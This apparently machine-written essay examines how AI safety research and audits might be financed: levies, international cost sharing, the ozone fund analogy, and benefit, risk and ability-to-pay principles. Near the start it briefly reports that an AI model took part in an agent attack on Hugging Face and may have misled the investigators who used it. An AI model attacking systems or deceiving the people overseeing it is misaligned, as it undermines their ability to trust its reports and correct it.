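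Later that month, the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Because the accord is voluntary, it does not require signatories to give up control over who audits them. Kalkar and colleagues think it endorses self-regulation and risks devaluing independent verification.

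METR's investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, according to a TIME report cited in TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The work took six days instead of the planned two. Investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to read more than 70,000 messages exchanged by about 1,200 agents. A version of the same model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

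Free credits are not evidence that OpenAI influenced the findings. But if the work takes longer than planned, as it did here, investigators who rely on them may need the company's goodwill in order to continue. A protected reserve could have covered the $400,000 and let the investigators decide when to stop.

Paying for the credits would not have solved the problem of using an OpenAI model to investigate OpenAI's agents. The investigators could have used another developer's model, but OpenAI might have objected to a competitor's system reading its confidential records. An open-weight model running on the investigators' own computers would have avoided both problems, if it was capable enough. A pooled fund could pay for those computers and keep them ready for the next incident.

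## Sharing the cost between countries

A levy or a compulsory audit fund works because a government can make every developer in its territory pay. But the government can't tax people abroad, even if they benefit just as much from safer AI, and its own taxpayers may object to paying on their behalf. Governments then face much the same problem as the five groups did when each decided alone how much to give.

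Jones's method suggests how large the shortfall could be. At an elasticity of 0.01, it gives an American safety budget of $34 billion a year, counting only American lives. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if people everywhere would give up the same fraction of their income for the same protection, the efficient budget for the world would be about $140 billion. A country with 1 per cent of world output would spend only $1.4 billion if it acted alone, and nothing if the United States were already spending $34 billion.

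National action can also drive AI developers to places with less burdensome rules, a risk Blomquist and colleagues call "regulatory flight". A levy of a fraction of 1 per cent probably wouldn't cause this by itself, but a high tax combined with strict rules might.

### Three ways efforts combine

Protection can depend on countries' combined efforts, only on the best single effort, or only on the weakest. If three countries spend $60 million, $30 million and $10 million on safety work, and spending reflects effort, the amount that matters is $100 million in the first case, $60 million in the second and $10 million in the third.

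| What decides protection | Effort that counts ($ million) | Where another $10 million helps | Example | Financing problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sum of all efforts | 100 | In any country | Published safety techniques | Sharing the cost |
| The best single effort | 60 | In the first country | A breakthrough in alignment | Backing the most capable team |
| The weakest effort | 10 | In the third country | Protection against the least careful developer | Helping the laggard |

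Published safety techniques add up because researchers in one country can build on findings from another. Each country can therefore benefit from research it didn't pay for, which gives it a reason to leave the funding to others. An agreement to share the cost would solve this free-rider problem.

Blomquist and colleagues suggest concentrating resources on problems that need only one breakthrough, such as formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification. But funders rarely know which team will succeed. Suppose a breakthrough would be worth $250 million to each of four countries, and a research team costs $100 million and has a 20 per cent chance of achieving it. One team is worth an expected $50 million to each country, so no country would pay for it alone, but it is worth $200 million to the four together. A second team matters only if the first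 fails, so it adds $160 million. A third adds $128 million and a fourth about $102 million, but a fifth would add less than it costs. The countries should therefore fund four teams together.

One country might gain enough to act alone. A country that valued the breakthrough at $600 million would pay for one team but not a second. Mancur Olson called a group with such a member "privileged". Blomquist and colleagues think great powers might supply some AI safety this way, although they could also provoke each other into racing.

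When the weakest effort determines everyone's protection, a country that cuts its spending can make itself less safe too, so free riding is less tempting. But a poor country may be unable to afford the precautions that richer ones want it to take. In the example, the richer countries would double the minimum effort by spending $10 million in the third country, and would achieve nothing by spending it at home. They should pay for agreed work rather than hand over cash, because a country that expects cash has a reason to keep its own effort low.

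Aid helps only if the least careful AI developer is short of money. That developer may be a rich company in a rich country, in which case it needs rules more than a grant. The capability of its systems also matters, because a careless developer with a weak model can do less harm than a slightly careless one with a frontier model.

### Rival states and military uses

In a March 2025 paper, Blomquist and colleagues at Oxford, Tsinghua and other institutions accept that markets will probably supply too little AI safety and that its benefits cross borders. They are less sure that calling it a global public good helps, and they propose a research agenda rather than a policy.

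Calling AI safety a public good may blur responsibility for it. A few developers and states create most of the risk, and if safety becomes everyone's job, they can blame everyone else for not paying. Companies might also do less research if governments expected them to give away the results. Blomquist and colleagues would start with national and regional rules, since nuclear, aviation and food safety all developed that way before becoming international. This keeps responsibility clear, but it could take too long given how fast AI is developing.

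Rivalry between states is harder to deal with. Each state may fear that if it spends on safety, its competitor will spend on weapons or economic advantage. Both would be better off if they both spent on safety, but neither wants to do so alone. The problem is worse because safety research can also make models more capable. A rival could use a method for seeing inside a model to build a more powerful one, perhaps for its military.

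Blomquist and colleagues think states can separate some safety work from this competition, including testing protocols, tools that detect harmful content, shutdown mechanisms and incident response procedures. They think technical alignment research and reliability improvements are much harder to separate. For sensitive findings, they suggest trusted intermediaries or partial disclosure. Rival states could therefore share the cost of much evaluation infrastructure fairly safely. They would find it harder to jointly fund exploratory alignment research, which depends most on collective funding.

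### Dividing the bill

Countries that agree to pay still have to decide who pays how much. The table divides a $100 million bill among four imaginary countries.

| Country | Equal shares ($ million) | By national income ($ million) | By AI revenue ($ million) | By lives protected ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader (300 million people, income $30 trillion) | 25 | 50 | 80 | 15 |
| Rich user (400 million, $18 trillion) | 25 | 30 | 15 | 20 |
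| Middle-income country (500 million, $9 trillion) | 25 | 15 | 5 | 25 |
| Poor country (800 million, $3 trillion) | 25 | 5 | 0 | 40 |

Equal shares are simple, but they ignore both wealth and population. They might suit a few rich governments paying for a small project.

Charging countries by expected benefit gives very different results depending on how officials measure benefit. If they count lives, the poor country pays the most. It would owe $13.6 billion of a $34 billion bill, or about 0.45 per cent of its national income, while the leader would owe about 0.02 per cent. If officials instead measure what people would pay for safety, and people everywhere would give up the same fraction of their income, the shares match the national income column. Lindahl's rule uses this second measure, so poor countries pay little, but their citizens' safety also gets little weight when the budget is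 set.

Dividing the cost by AI revenue would put most of it on the country whose companies earn the most, which would make that country the most likely to refuse. The shares also depend on where officials count a sale. If they count it in the customer's country instead of the developer's, a rich country that buys AI from abroad pays much more. National income is a cruder measure, but statisticians already publish it and governments already use it to divide shared costs.

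### The ozone fund

The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, has a fund that uses such a formula. Mint's *Kigali Amendment at 10* explains that developed countries pay into it to cover poorer countries' agreed additional costs of complying. Since 1991, the fund has paid to convert factories and train people who service cooling equipment. It helps countries that lag behind because emissions anywhere damage the same ozone layer.

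Article 10 of the Montreal Protocol bases contributions on the United Nations scale of assessments. That scale starts with each country's share of world income, reduces it for countries with low income per head or heavy debts, and limits the largest share to 22 per cent. Only developed countries pay into the ozone fund, so their UN shares are scaled up to cover the fund's whole budget. If those shares added up to 60 per cent and the ceiling did not apply, a country with a UN share of 6 per cent would owe a tenth of the fund's new money.

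The treaty has overseen the phase-out of 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). Governments provided the fund with a record $965 million for 2024 to 2026. allAfrica's *Rwanda* reports that an expert panel then estimated the fund would need $1.230 billion to $1.692 billion for the next three years. In November 2026, governments agreed on $695 million, according to the Ozone Secretariat, of which $335 million was unspent money from earlier years. The remaining $360 million, in new contributions, is between a fifth and a third of the panel's estimate.

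The formula sets each country's share, but governments negotiate the total every three years. Donors that want to pay less can argue for a smaller fund without disputing their percentages. Free riding may not explain the whole gap, though. The fund had $335 million left over, so it may also have had trouble spending its money.

A formula for dividing costs doesn't guarantee that countries will pay on time. The UN uses one for its regular budget, and a member whose arrears reach two years' contributions can lose its vote in the General Assembly. Even so, the United States, the largest contributor, has repeatedly paid late.

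AI safety would be harder to finance through a fund like the one for ozone. The ozone fund mostly helps countries switch to substitutes that engineers already understand, so experts can estimate the cost of converting each factory. Nobody can estimate the cost of alignment research in the same way. Scientists can also check countries' reports against measurements of the atmosphere. The Ozone Secretariat says they have found a persistent gap between reported and observed emissions of HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas. There would be no similar physical measurement to check a country's claim that its AI developers were taking precautions.

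### Who pays jointly for AI safety

AI safety seems to have nothing like the ozone fund. The closest arrangement is the Alignment Project, but its contributions are voluntary, and the three countries whose public bodies support it are all rich.

Private donors are also trying to bring in governments beyond the United States and China. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offers about $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million, for work on how these countries could make AI safer. It suggests that they could serve as independent evaluators or check compliance with agreements between the great powers. It has no fixed list of countries, but its examples, from France to Singapore, are again all rich.

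Poorer countries have taken part in testing more than in funding decisions. Adan and colleagues examined three joint exercises by an international network of ten government AI safety institutes. Kenya, the only African member, wrote new tests on fraud, phishing and impersonation for a 2025 exercise on AI agents, but the institutes leading the exercise ran those tests and scored the results with their own tools. The published reports do not show Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three exercises, so national income can't fully explain who ran the models. Either country may have chosen its role.

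The richer countries had a practical reason to give Kenya more control. In the exercise on agents, automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and India wasn't a member of the network. Models also produce more harmful content in languages with little training data. Anyone can translate a dangerous request into such a language, so a safeguard that fails in Kiswahili may leave people in London unprotected too.

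Some independent testing is cheap. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan group, ran one speech-recognition study with a foundation grant and about 20 hours of rented or donated processor time, and kept control of the design and results. Testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities costs far more. Adan and colleagues want each participating country to have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of a testing exercise, with several years of funding.

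None of that would give poorer countries a vote on the budget. The UN climate fund for loss and damage does give them one. Its board has 14 members from developing countries and 12 from developed ones, according to Climate Funds Update (2026). That majority can decide where the money goes, but it can't make anyone contribute. The fund had only $817 million in pledges, and four countries added just $16 million in 2025.

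### Small coalitions and matching promises

Sceptics can find plenty of evidence in climate finance that countries will free ride. The Adaptation Fund, which helps developing countries cope with climate change, seeks at least $300 million a year in voluntary contributions. It has missed that target since 2022, and the 2025 UN climate conference brought in $134.93 million, according to IIED's *Putting pledges into practice*. Yeni Şafak's *COP31 pledges to Adaptation Fund reach only $50.2 million* reports that the 2026 conference raised a sixth of the target. Spain, Germany and Ireland pledged about 91 per cent of that, while the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Italy and Australia pledged nothing.

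Voluntary pledges can raise more. In April 2026, donor countries promised an initial $3.9 billion over four years to the Global Environment Facility (2026), which pays for environmental projects in developing countries. That is nearly 20 times as much a year as the Adaptation Fund's latest pledges. Donors may also have more reason to pay for AI safety than for another country's flood defences, because AI safety protects their own citizens.

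A few countries can make progress without waiting for the rest. Suppose the four countries in the table value safety research in proportion to their incomes, so that a in the earlier formula is 100, 60, 30 and 10. The efficient budget is again $200 million, but the leader gives $100 million and the others nothing. The leader then promises to add $2 for every $1 that the rich user pays. The rich user contributes about $27 million, the leader adds another $53 million, and the budget rises to $180 million. The leader ends up about $5 million better off and the rich user about $9 million, while the other two countries still pay nothing.

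But the promise has to be binding. Once the rich user has paid, the leader could gain by cutting its original $100 million, because the last dollar of research is worth only 56 cents to it. An assurance contract between the two governments could prevent this if a third party held the money until both had paid. Larger coalitions are harder to sustain. In 1994 the economist Scott Barrett showed in a theoretical model that an agreement that countries are free to leave can keep many members only when they have little to gain from cooperating.

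The Montreal Protocol makes staying out costly by restricting trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that haven't joined. A coalition on AI safety could similarly reserve some benefits for members, such as shared computing power or a vote on which projects to fund. Withholding the safety findings themselves would be unwise, because the countries left out might include the one with the least careful developer.

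## Who should pay when the gains are concentrated

Once a country has agreed its share of a safety bill, it still has to decide which people and companies will pay. Faivre and Cen (2026) point out in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that the people who profit from AI are usually not the ones who bear its harms. In Ohio's data-centre corridor, for example, the utility AEP Ohio told households to expect a $27 increase in their electricity bills in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres.

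A government could charge people according to what they gain, the risk they create or what they can afford. All three principles have serious defenders, and the bills for the same safety work can be very different depending on which principle the government uses.

### Paying for what you gain

The benefit principle is the moral idea behind Lindahl's tax. The argument has four premises:

1. Safety work makes a person better off.
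2. The work depends on payments from the people it protects.
3. Nobody can reasonably refuse to support a scheme that leaves them better off, provided it doesn't wrong them and they can afford the charge.
4. People who gain more have less reason to object to paying more.

If all four hold, everyone who gains from safety work owes a share of its cost in proportion to their gain. Voyiakis (2025) defends a version of this in *The moral force of the benefit principle*, using Adam Smith's example of a toll bridge. The people who cross are better off, their tolls maintain the bridge, and those who don't value it can avoid paying. The bridge also takes nothing that already belonged to them.

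Matthew Weinzierl extends the idea to income tax by treating people's ability to earn as partly a product of public goods, whereas most tax theory takes it as given. On that view, a developer that earns billions owes a lot because its profits depend on public goods such as the courts that enforce its contracts. Voyiakis reports that this approach can justify taxes fairly close to real ones, including higher rates for the rich. But *Understanding Different Approaches to Benefit-Based Taxation* (Scherf and Weinzierl, 2020) describes four major approaches to such a tax, so people who accept the principle can still disagree about how much each taxpayer owes.

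Causing someone's gain doesn't always justify charging for it. Voyiakis notes that a new shopping mall may bring customers to nearby shops, but its owners can't charge those shops for the benefit. This matters for Bernie Sanders's U.S. Senate bill, which is based on the argument that AI gets its economic value from humanity's books, code and research, so the public should share the wealth. A tax on developers doesn't pay for books that people have already written, so on Voyiakis's account it isn't payment for a benefit. The bill also contains a separate allegation that AI's owners stole creative work. Faivre and Cen cite a case in which a court held that Anthropic's use of copyrighted books for training was fair use.

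The hardest case for the benefit principle is a person who gains more because they need more. Voyiakis imagines a disabled person whose mobility vehicle can cross the river only by the toll bridge. The bridge is worth more to them than to most people, so a strict benefit principle would charge them more. He thinks they could reasonably refuse to pay the extra, because their need comes from bad luck and the others could share the cost at little expense to each. Applying the principle strictly to AI safety would similarly send large bills to hospitals with old computers, because a cyberattack would hurt them most.

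Murphy and Nagel (2002) argue in *The Myth of Ownership* that pre-tax income has no independent moral significance, because property rights come from a set of laws that includes the tax system. On their view, a developer can't complain that a levy takes what it already owned, and what matters is whether the whole economic system is just. Critics such as Geoffrey Brennan reply that people can have some moral claim to their pre-tax income even if it isn't absolute. That seems right, but it doesn't automatically entitle developers to treat their present profits as the starting point for judging a levy.

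Murphy and Nagel reject the idea that all taxes should be based on how much each person benefits, since this would make destitute people pay for their own income support. They accept that taxing by benefit may be the best way to fund public goods if the distribution of wealth is already just.

### Where to start counting

To charge people for a gain, officials must choose a baseline to measure it from. Suppose that AI without safety work would earn developers $100 billion a year and leave the public $20 billion worse off. Safety work costing $15 billion would raise developers' profit to $110 billion and leave the public $40 billion better off, before anyone pays for it. The table divides the $15 billion cost in proportion to each side's gain, measured from three baselines.

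| Starting point | Developers' gain ($ billion) | Public's gain ($ billion) | Developers pay ($ billion) | Public pays ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI without safety work | 10 | 60 | 2.1 | 12.9 |
| AI without safety work, but developers compensate the public for harm | 30 | 40 | 6.4 | 8.6 |
| No AI | 110 | 40 | 11.0 | 4.0 |

The public receives 86 per cent of the benefit and owes most of the cost if the benefit is measured against a world with AI but no safety work. If the comparison is with a world without AI, developers receive 73 per cent of the benefit.

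Developers can defend the first comparison because, like Lindahl's tax, it measures only what the safety work changes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, also supports the developers' account of who gains. It describes safety as a collective-action problem in which a developer that slows down to invest in safety puts itself at a direct competitive disadvantage, while society at large benefits.

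The public can defend using no AI as the baseline if that is the real alternative. If the government would ban AI that left people worse off, developers could not operate without safety work, and their whole $110 billion profit would depend on it. If the government would allow unsafe AI, developers would make $100 billion of that profit without safety work. The right baseline therefore depends partly on the law, which is broadly consistent with Murphy and Nagel's argument.

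The middle row is the easiest to defend morally if developers have no right to impose the harm. Voyiakis imagines someone who steals a person's planks and land, builds a bridge and then charges the victim to cross it. The victim may find the bridge useful but can still refuse to pay. Similarly, the first $20 billion of the public's gain would only remove a harm that developers should not have caused. The remaining $40 billion is a real benefit, and asking the public to pay something for it isn't obviously unfair.

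Only a few companies build frontier AI, and a hospital can't escape AI-assisted cyberattacks by choosing not to use AI. Developers might answer that people impose risks on one another all the time, and that nobody expects drivers to compensate every pedestrian they pass. But most people both create the risk from driving and gain from the freedom to drive.

Making people pay to be spared a risk also rewards developers for creating more of it. If unsafe AI would cost the public $40 billion instead of $20 billion, the public's share of the benefit from safety work would rise from 86 to 89 per cent, so more dangerous developers would pay a smaller share of its cost. The public may be wise to pay for protection, but that doesn't entitle the developers who create the risk to charge for it.

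A duty to compensate would also give developers a reason to pay the whole cost of safety work voluntarily. It would raise their gain from the work from $10 billion to $30 billion. The work costs $15 billion, so they won't pay for it themselves without the duty.

The public's $20 billion loss is a net figure, so some people's losses could be larger. For example, customers could gain $50 billion while people who never use AI lose $70 billion. The customers' gains don't help the people who lose, so developers would owe $70 billion in compensation, not $20 billion.

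### Paying for the risk you create

The case for charging whoever creates the risk has three premises:

1. Developers expose other people to a risk without their consent.
2. Anyone who does this owes the cost of reducing the risk.
3. Safety research and audits are part of that cost.

In *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, Handfield and Pisciotta defend David McCarthy's theory that people are liable for imposing a risk of harm on others. This theory suits AI catastrophes better than a rule that imposes liability only after harm occurs, because the victims may not be alive to sue and the developer may not be able to pay.

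Ohio has applied similar reasoning to the financial risk of building power lines that data centres may not use. Its regulator makes large data centres pay for at least 85 per cent of their contracted electricity capacity for up to 12 years, even if they use less. The companies whose uncertain plans create the risk therefore bear most of it, although critics say the rule has flaws.

The principle is hard to apply to people who couldn't have known they were doing harm. In *Climate change and the duties of the advantaged*, Caney (2010) discusses countries that burned fossil fuels before anyone understood climate change, and suggests that they should still pay, but no more than they gained. By the same reasoning, an AI researcher who published a training method years ago and earned nothing from it would owe nothing. A company that earned $5 billion from a product it couldn't have known was dangerous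 could owe up to that amount. Today's frontier developers can't easily plead ignorance. Anthropic, for example, has said that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as The Straits Times reports.

Caney also finds that making polluters pay does not cover the full cost. Some polluters are dead, some are too poor to pay, and some of the damage has natural causes. Similar gaps can arise with AI when a start-up releases an open-weight model and then goes bankrupt, or when an anonymous criminal removes a model's safeguards. Someone else has to pay for protection in these cases.

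In *Climate Change and the Duties of the Disadvantaged*, Knight objects that Caney treats easily avoided emissions the same as those that are hard to avoid, and asks very little of poor polluters even when they caused the costs. The first objection seems important for AI. A developer that skips a cheap test has less excuse than one whose model carries a risk that nobody yet knows how to remove, so a fair charge would be higher for the first developer even if their models were equally dangerous.

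Shareholders and customers may also gain from dangerous AI without creating the danger. *Allocating the Burdens of Climate Action* lists "beneficiary-pays" as one of the three principles climate ethicists mostly use. Unlike Lindahl's idea, which charges people for what they gain from protection, this principle charges them for what they gain from the harmful activity. Under it, a pension saver whose fund owned AI shares might owe money for a developer's carelessness. *Should the beneficiaries pay?* (2015) argues that the principle is implausible in general and should be dropped. For AI companies the dispute may not matter much, because charging the company already lowers the value of its shares.

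### Paying what you can afford

The ability-to-pay principle doesn't ask who caused the danger. The argument is:

1. If nobody pays for safety, the victims bear the cost.
2. A given payment is a smaller sacrifice for a rich person than for a poor one.
3. If those at fault can't pay, the cost should fall on the people it hurts least.

Voyiakis cites guidance from the US Office of Management and Budget that puts a rough number on the second premise. It implies that a dollar is worth about 25 times as much to someone who earns $20,000 a year as to someone who earns $200,000.

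Rich people may object that they shouldn't have to pay for a problem they didn't cause. Caney replies that every option burdens some innocent people. The alternatives are to charge the poor or leave the victims unprotected, and both groups would have more reason to complain than the rich.

The question is harder when two people are equally rich, but one founded an AI company and the other inherited a furniture business. Caney would ask the founder to pay more because the founder's wealth came from endangering others. Both can argue that high taxes restrict their freedom or discourage investment, but only the heir can also argue that the fortune was made harmlessly. Caney would still ask the heir to pay something, just as people think a bystander should help a stranger who falls ill.

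The Blog of the APA (2021) makes two further objections. If the duty has nothing to do with who caused the problem, it is less clear why anyone owes it. A charge on wealth may also penalise good conduct, if good conduct is what made someone better able to pay. The principle can divide a bill but, as Voyiakis points out, it does not determine how much safety work to buy. Officials still need something like the Samuelson condition for that.

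Caney's combination of the two principles seems suited to AI. Developers would pay first for the risks they create, and general taxes that rise with income would cover the rest. The benefit principle would still help set the budget, and it could justify charging companies for work that improves their products.

### Who gains from frontier AI

How much the owners of AI companies seem able to pay depends on how officials measure their gains. Suppose a developer has revenue of $50 billion a year and spends $55 billion, making a loss of $5 billion. Investors who expect large profits later may still value it at $1 trillion. A 1 per cent charge would raise $500 million on revenue, nothing on profit and $10 billion on share value.

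A developer can have low profits even if its customers pay enough to cover the cost of serving them. According to Gan, one frontier developer's accounts for 2026 show that at least 73 per cent of its spending on computing power was for uses other than serving paying customers. Much of that money is an investment in future models, so current profits may understate what the owners expect to gain.

| Group | How it gains or loses | What the evidence shows | Main weakness |
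|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | Share value | Anthropic's seven co-founders held shares worth about $140 billion at the listing price | The price can fall |
| Other investors | Share value | Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in early 2026 to $1.5 trillion in November | Some of the increase came from new money, and late buyers missed it |
| Employees | Pay and shares | Many of Anthropic's 5,300 employees own enough shares to plan large gifts | Many can't yet sell most of their shares |
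| Customers | Value beyond the price they pay | No figure in company accounts | Hard to observe |
| Other workers | Wages and jobs | Companies have cut thousands of jobs after investing in AI | The companies may have had other reasons |

The founders have pledged 80 per cent of their shares, according to an Associated Press story on KQED. The pledged shares were worth $112 billion at the listing price, so the founders' total holdings were worth about $140 billion, or an average of about $20 billion each. If they all kept their promise, they would still have an average of about $4 billion each. Elon Musk held about 6.42 billion SpaceX shares in June, according to The Straits Times. He has promised to give one share to every American child, which would take about 1 per cent of his shares, though SpaceX launches rockets as well as building AI.

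Someone who bought Anthropic shares at the listing price has already paid for the profits investors expect. An unexpected levy would lower the value of those shares, while an early investor who had sold would keep the whole gain. A government that wants to collect from the people who gained most would therefore have to act before they sell or tax their profit from the sale.

Customers may gain more in total than owners do. In the earlier example of a $100 billion market for AI services, customers would get about $50 billion of value beyond what they paid. That number comes from an invented demand curve, but it illustrates why share prices, which don't measure customers' gains, can't show who gains most. The total gain may be spread more widely than share value, much of which clearly belongs to a few people.

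The evidence on workers is weaker still. According to The Straits Times, many companies that cut jobs attributed the cuts to AI's efficiency, but managers may prefer that explanation to admitting poor sales. Some workers will also earn more because AI makes them more productive.

Gan raises the related question of whether extra computing power for safety should come from customers or from research on more capable models. Taking it from customers cuts their services immediately, while taking it from research makes them wait longer for better models and for the computing power that will become free when the research is finished. The better source is whichever removes more risk for each unit of service customers lose.

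In Gan's baseline, capability research takes half of the computing power. Customers are then the better source if they would receive more than 63.5 per cent of the computing power once the research was finished. If research takes more than about 64 per cent from the start, research is the better source even if customers could use all the computing power it later frees. The 73 per cent research share in the developer's accounts therefore suggests that research is the better source, though that figure may include safety work and internal use. The model leaves out shareholders' losses, so it can't show whether customers or owners *owe* the money.

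### When the rich will pay more for safety

The Samuelson condition adds up what people would pay, and rich people can pay more for the same protection. Suppose a safety fund can spend $1 million to test the AI system at either a private clinic or a public hospital. The clinic has 1,000 patients who each earn $200,000 a year, and the hospital has 10,000 who each earn $20,000. Either test would improve each patient's life equally by removing the same small risk.

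If a dollar is worth 25 times as much to a hospital patient as to a clinic patient, the clinic patient might pay $2,500 for the test and the hospital patient only $100. The clinic test is then worth $2.5 million and the hospital test $1 million. The clinic test is the efficient choice, although the hospital test would protect ten times as many people.

Officials can avoid this by valuing everyone's safety equally, as American agencies do when they use a single figure for the value of a statistical life. At the average valuation of about $318 a patient, the hospital test is worth $3.2 million and the clinic test $318,000. But if the government charged everyone $318, hospital patients would pay three times what the protection was worth to them. Valuing lives equally is therefore hard to combine with charging people by how much they benefit, and someone richer has to pay part of the bill.

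### Efficient safety and fair taxes

Many economists would still test the clinic's system and compensate the hospital patients with money. The government could tax each clinic patient $1,200 and give each hospital patient $120. The clinic patients would be $1,300 better off, and the hospital patients would have $120 instead of protection worth $100 to them. Both groups would do better than if the fund had tested the hospital's system.

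This is the case for separating the supply of public goods from redistribution. The economists Richard and Peggy Musgrave, whom Voyiakis quotes, add the political argument that people who want public services shouldn't have to oppose them because they dislike redistribution. Sanders's bill could create this problem, since a voter who wants public representatives to press AI companies on safety would also have to accept government ownership of half of each company.

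But the hospital patients gain only if the government sends the $120 after testing the clinic's system. Lindahl assumed a fair distribution of property and dismissed the idea of "a just portion of an unjust whole". An economist who recommends testing the clinic's system because the government could compensate the hospital patients has not shown that the policy is good for them.

General taxes may not spread AI's gains soon. Ramzanali found that some leading developers pay no federal corporate income tax, and the new AI taxes described earlier are still proposals. Faivre and Cen see tax as one of the more promising routes through Congress, because a procedure called budget reconciliation lets the Senate pass major tax bills by a simple majority. But a later majority could use the same procedure to cut the tax.

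Wicksell's idea of voting on spending and its funding together offers a partial answer. A bill could combine a safety levy on developers with relief for poorer people if prices rise. This would make the relief harder to forget but bring back the Musgraves' problem, because opponents of the relief might reject the safety work too. A levy of 0.2 per cent would probably raise prices too little to justify that risk, but relief would be much more necessary with a token tax of 10 per cent.

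### When donors decide

The owners of AI companies may redistribute some of their gains voluntarily before governments do. Anthropic's fund, its founders' pledge and its matching programme together dedicate roughly 20 per cent of the company's shares to public purposes, according to The Straits Times. Those shares are worth about $300 billion at the listing value. They could pay for a great deal of safety work, but the owners and the company would decide how much to spend and on what.

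Relying on donations raises a question of political equality. If AI puts everyone at risk, everyone seems to have an equal claim to help decide how society responds, but donations give influence in proportion to wealth. The average Anthropic co-founder has pledged about $16 billion, 160 million times as much as someone who gives $100. The objection would apply even if every founder chose excellent projects, because other people would have no say in the choice.

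Donors can reply that a gift takes away nobody's vote and leaves legislatures free to fund other work. Donors may also protect people whom voters neglect, including foreigners and future generations. These are good defences of paying for an unpopular line of research, but they are weaker when donors pay for work that affects what everyone must accept, such as the tests used to decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

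Tax relief further weakens the donors' defence. If a deduction saves a donor 35 cents for every dollar given, a $1 billion gift costs the government $350 million in lost tax. Other taxpayers must make up the difference or accept fewer public services, but they don't help choose the projects.

Musk's plan to give shares directly to families avoids donor control but not free riding. A donor or government could instead give every adult a $10 voucher redeemable only for approved safety projects. With 260 million adults, this would direct up to $2.6 billion to safety work. Nobody could gain by keeping a voucher, and everyone would have the same amount to spend.

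But voucher holders would have little reason to study the projects, and well-advertised ones might get the most money. Donors could also give the money to a public research council and let it choose, as the British government does with the research share of its gambling levy. That would give citizens some control through the politicians who appoint the council, but it would make the research easier for a hostile government to suppress.
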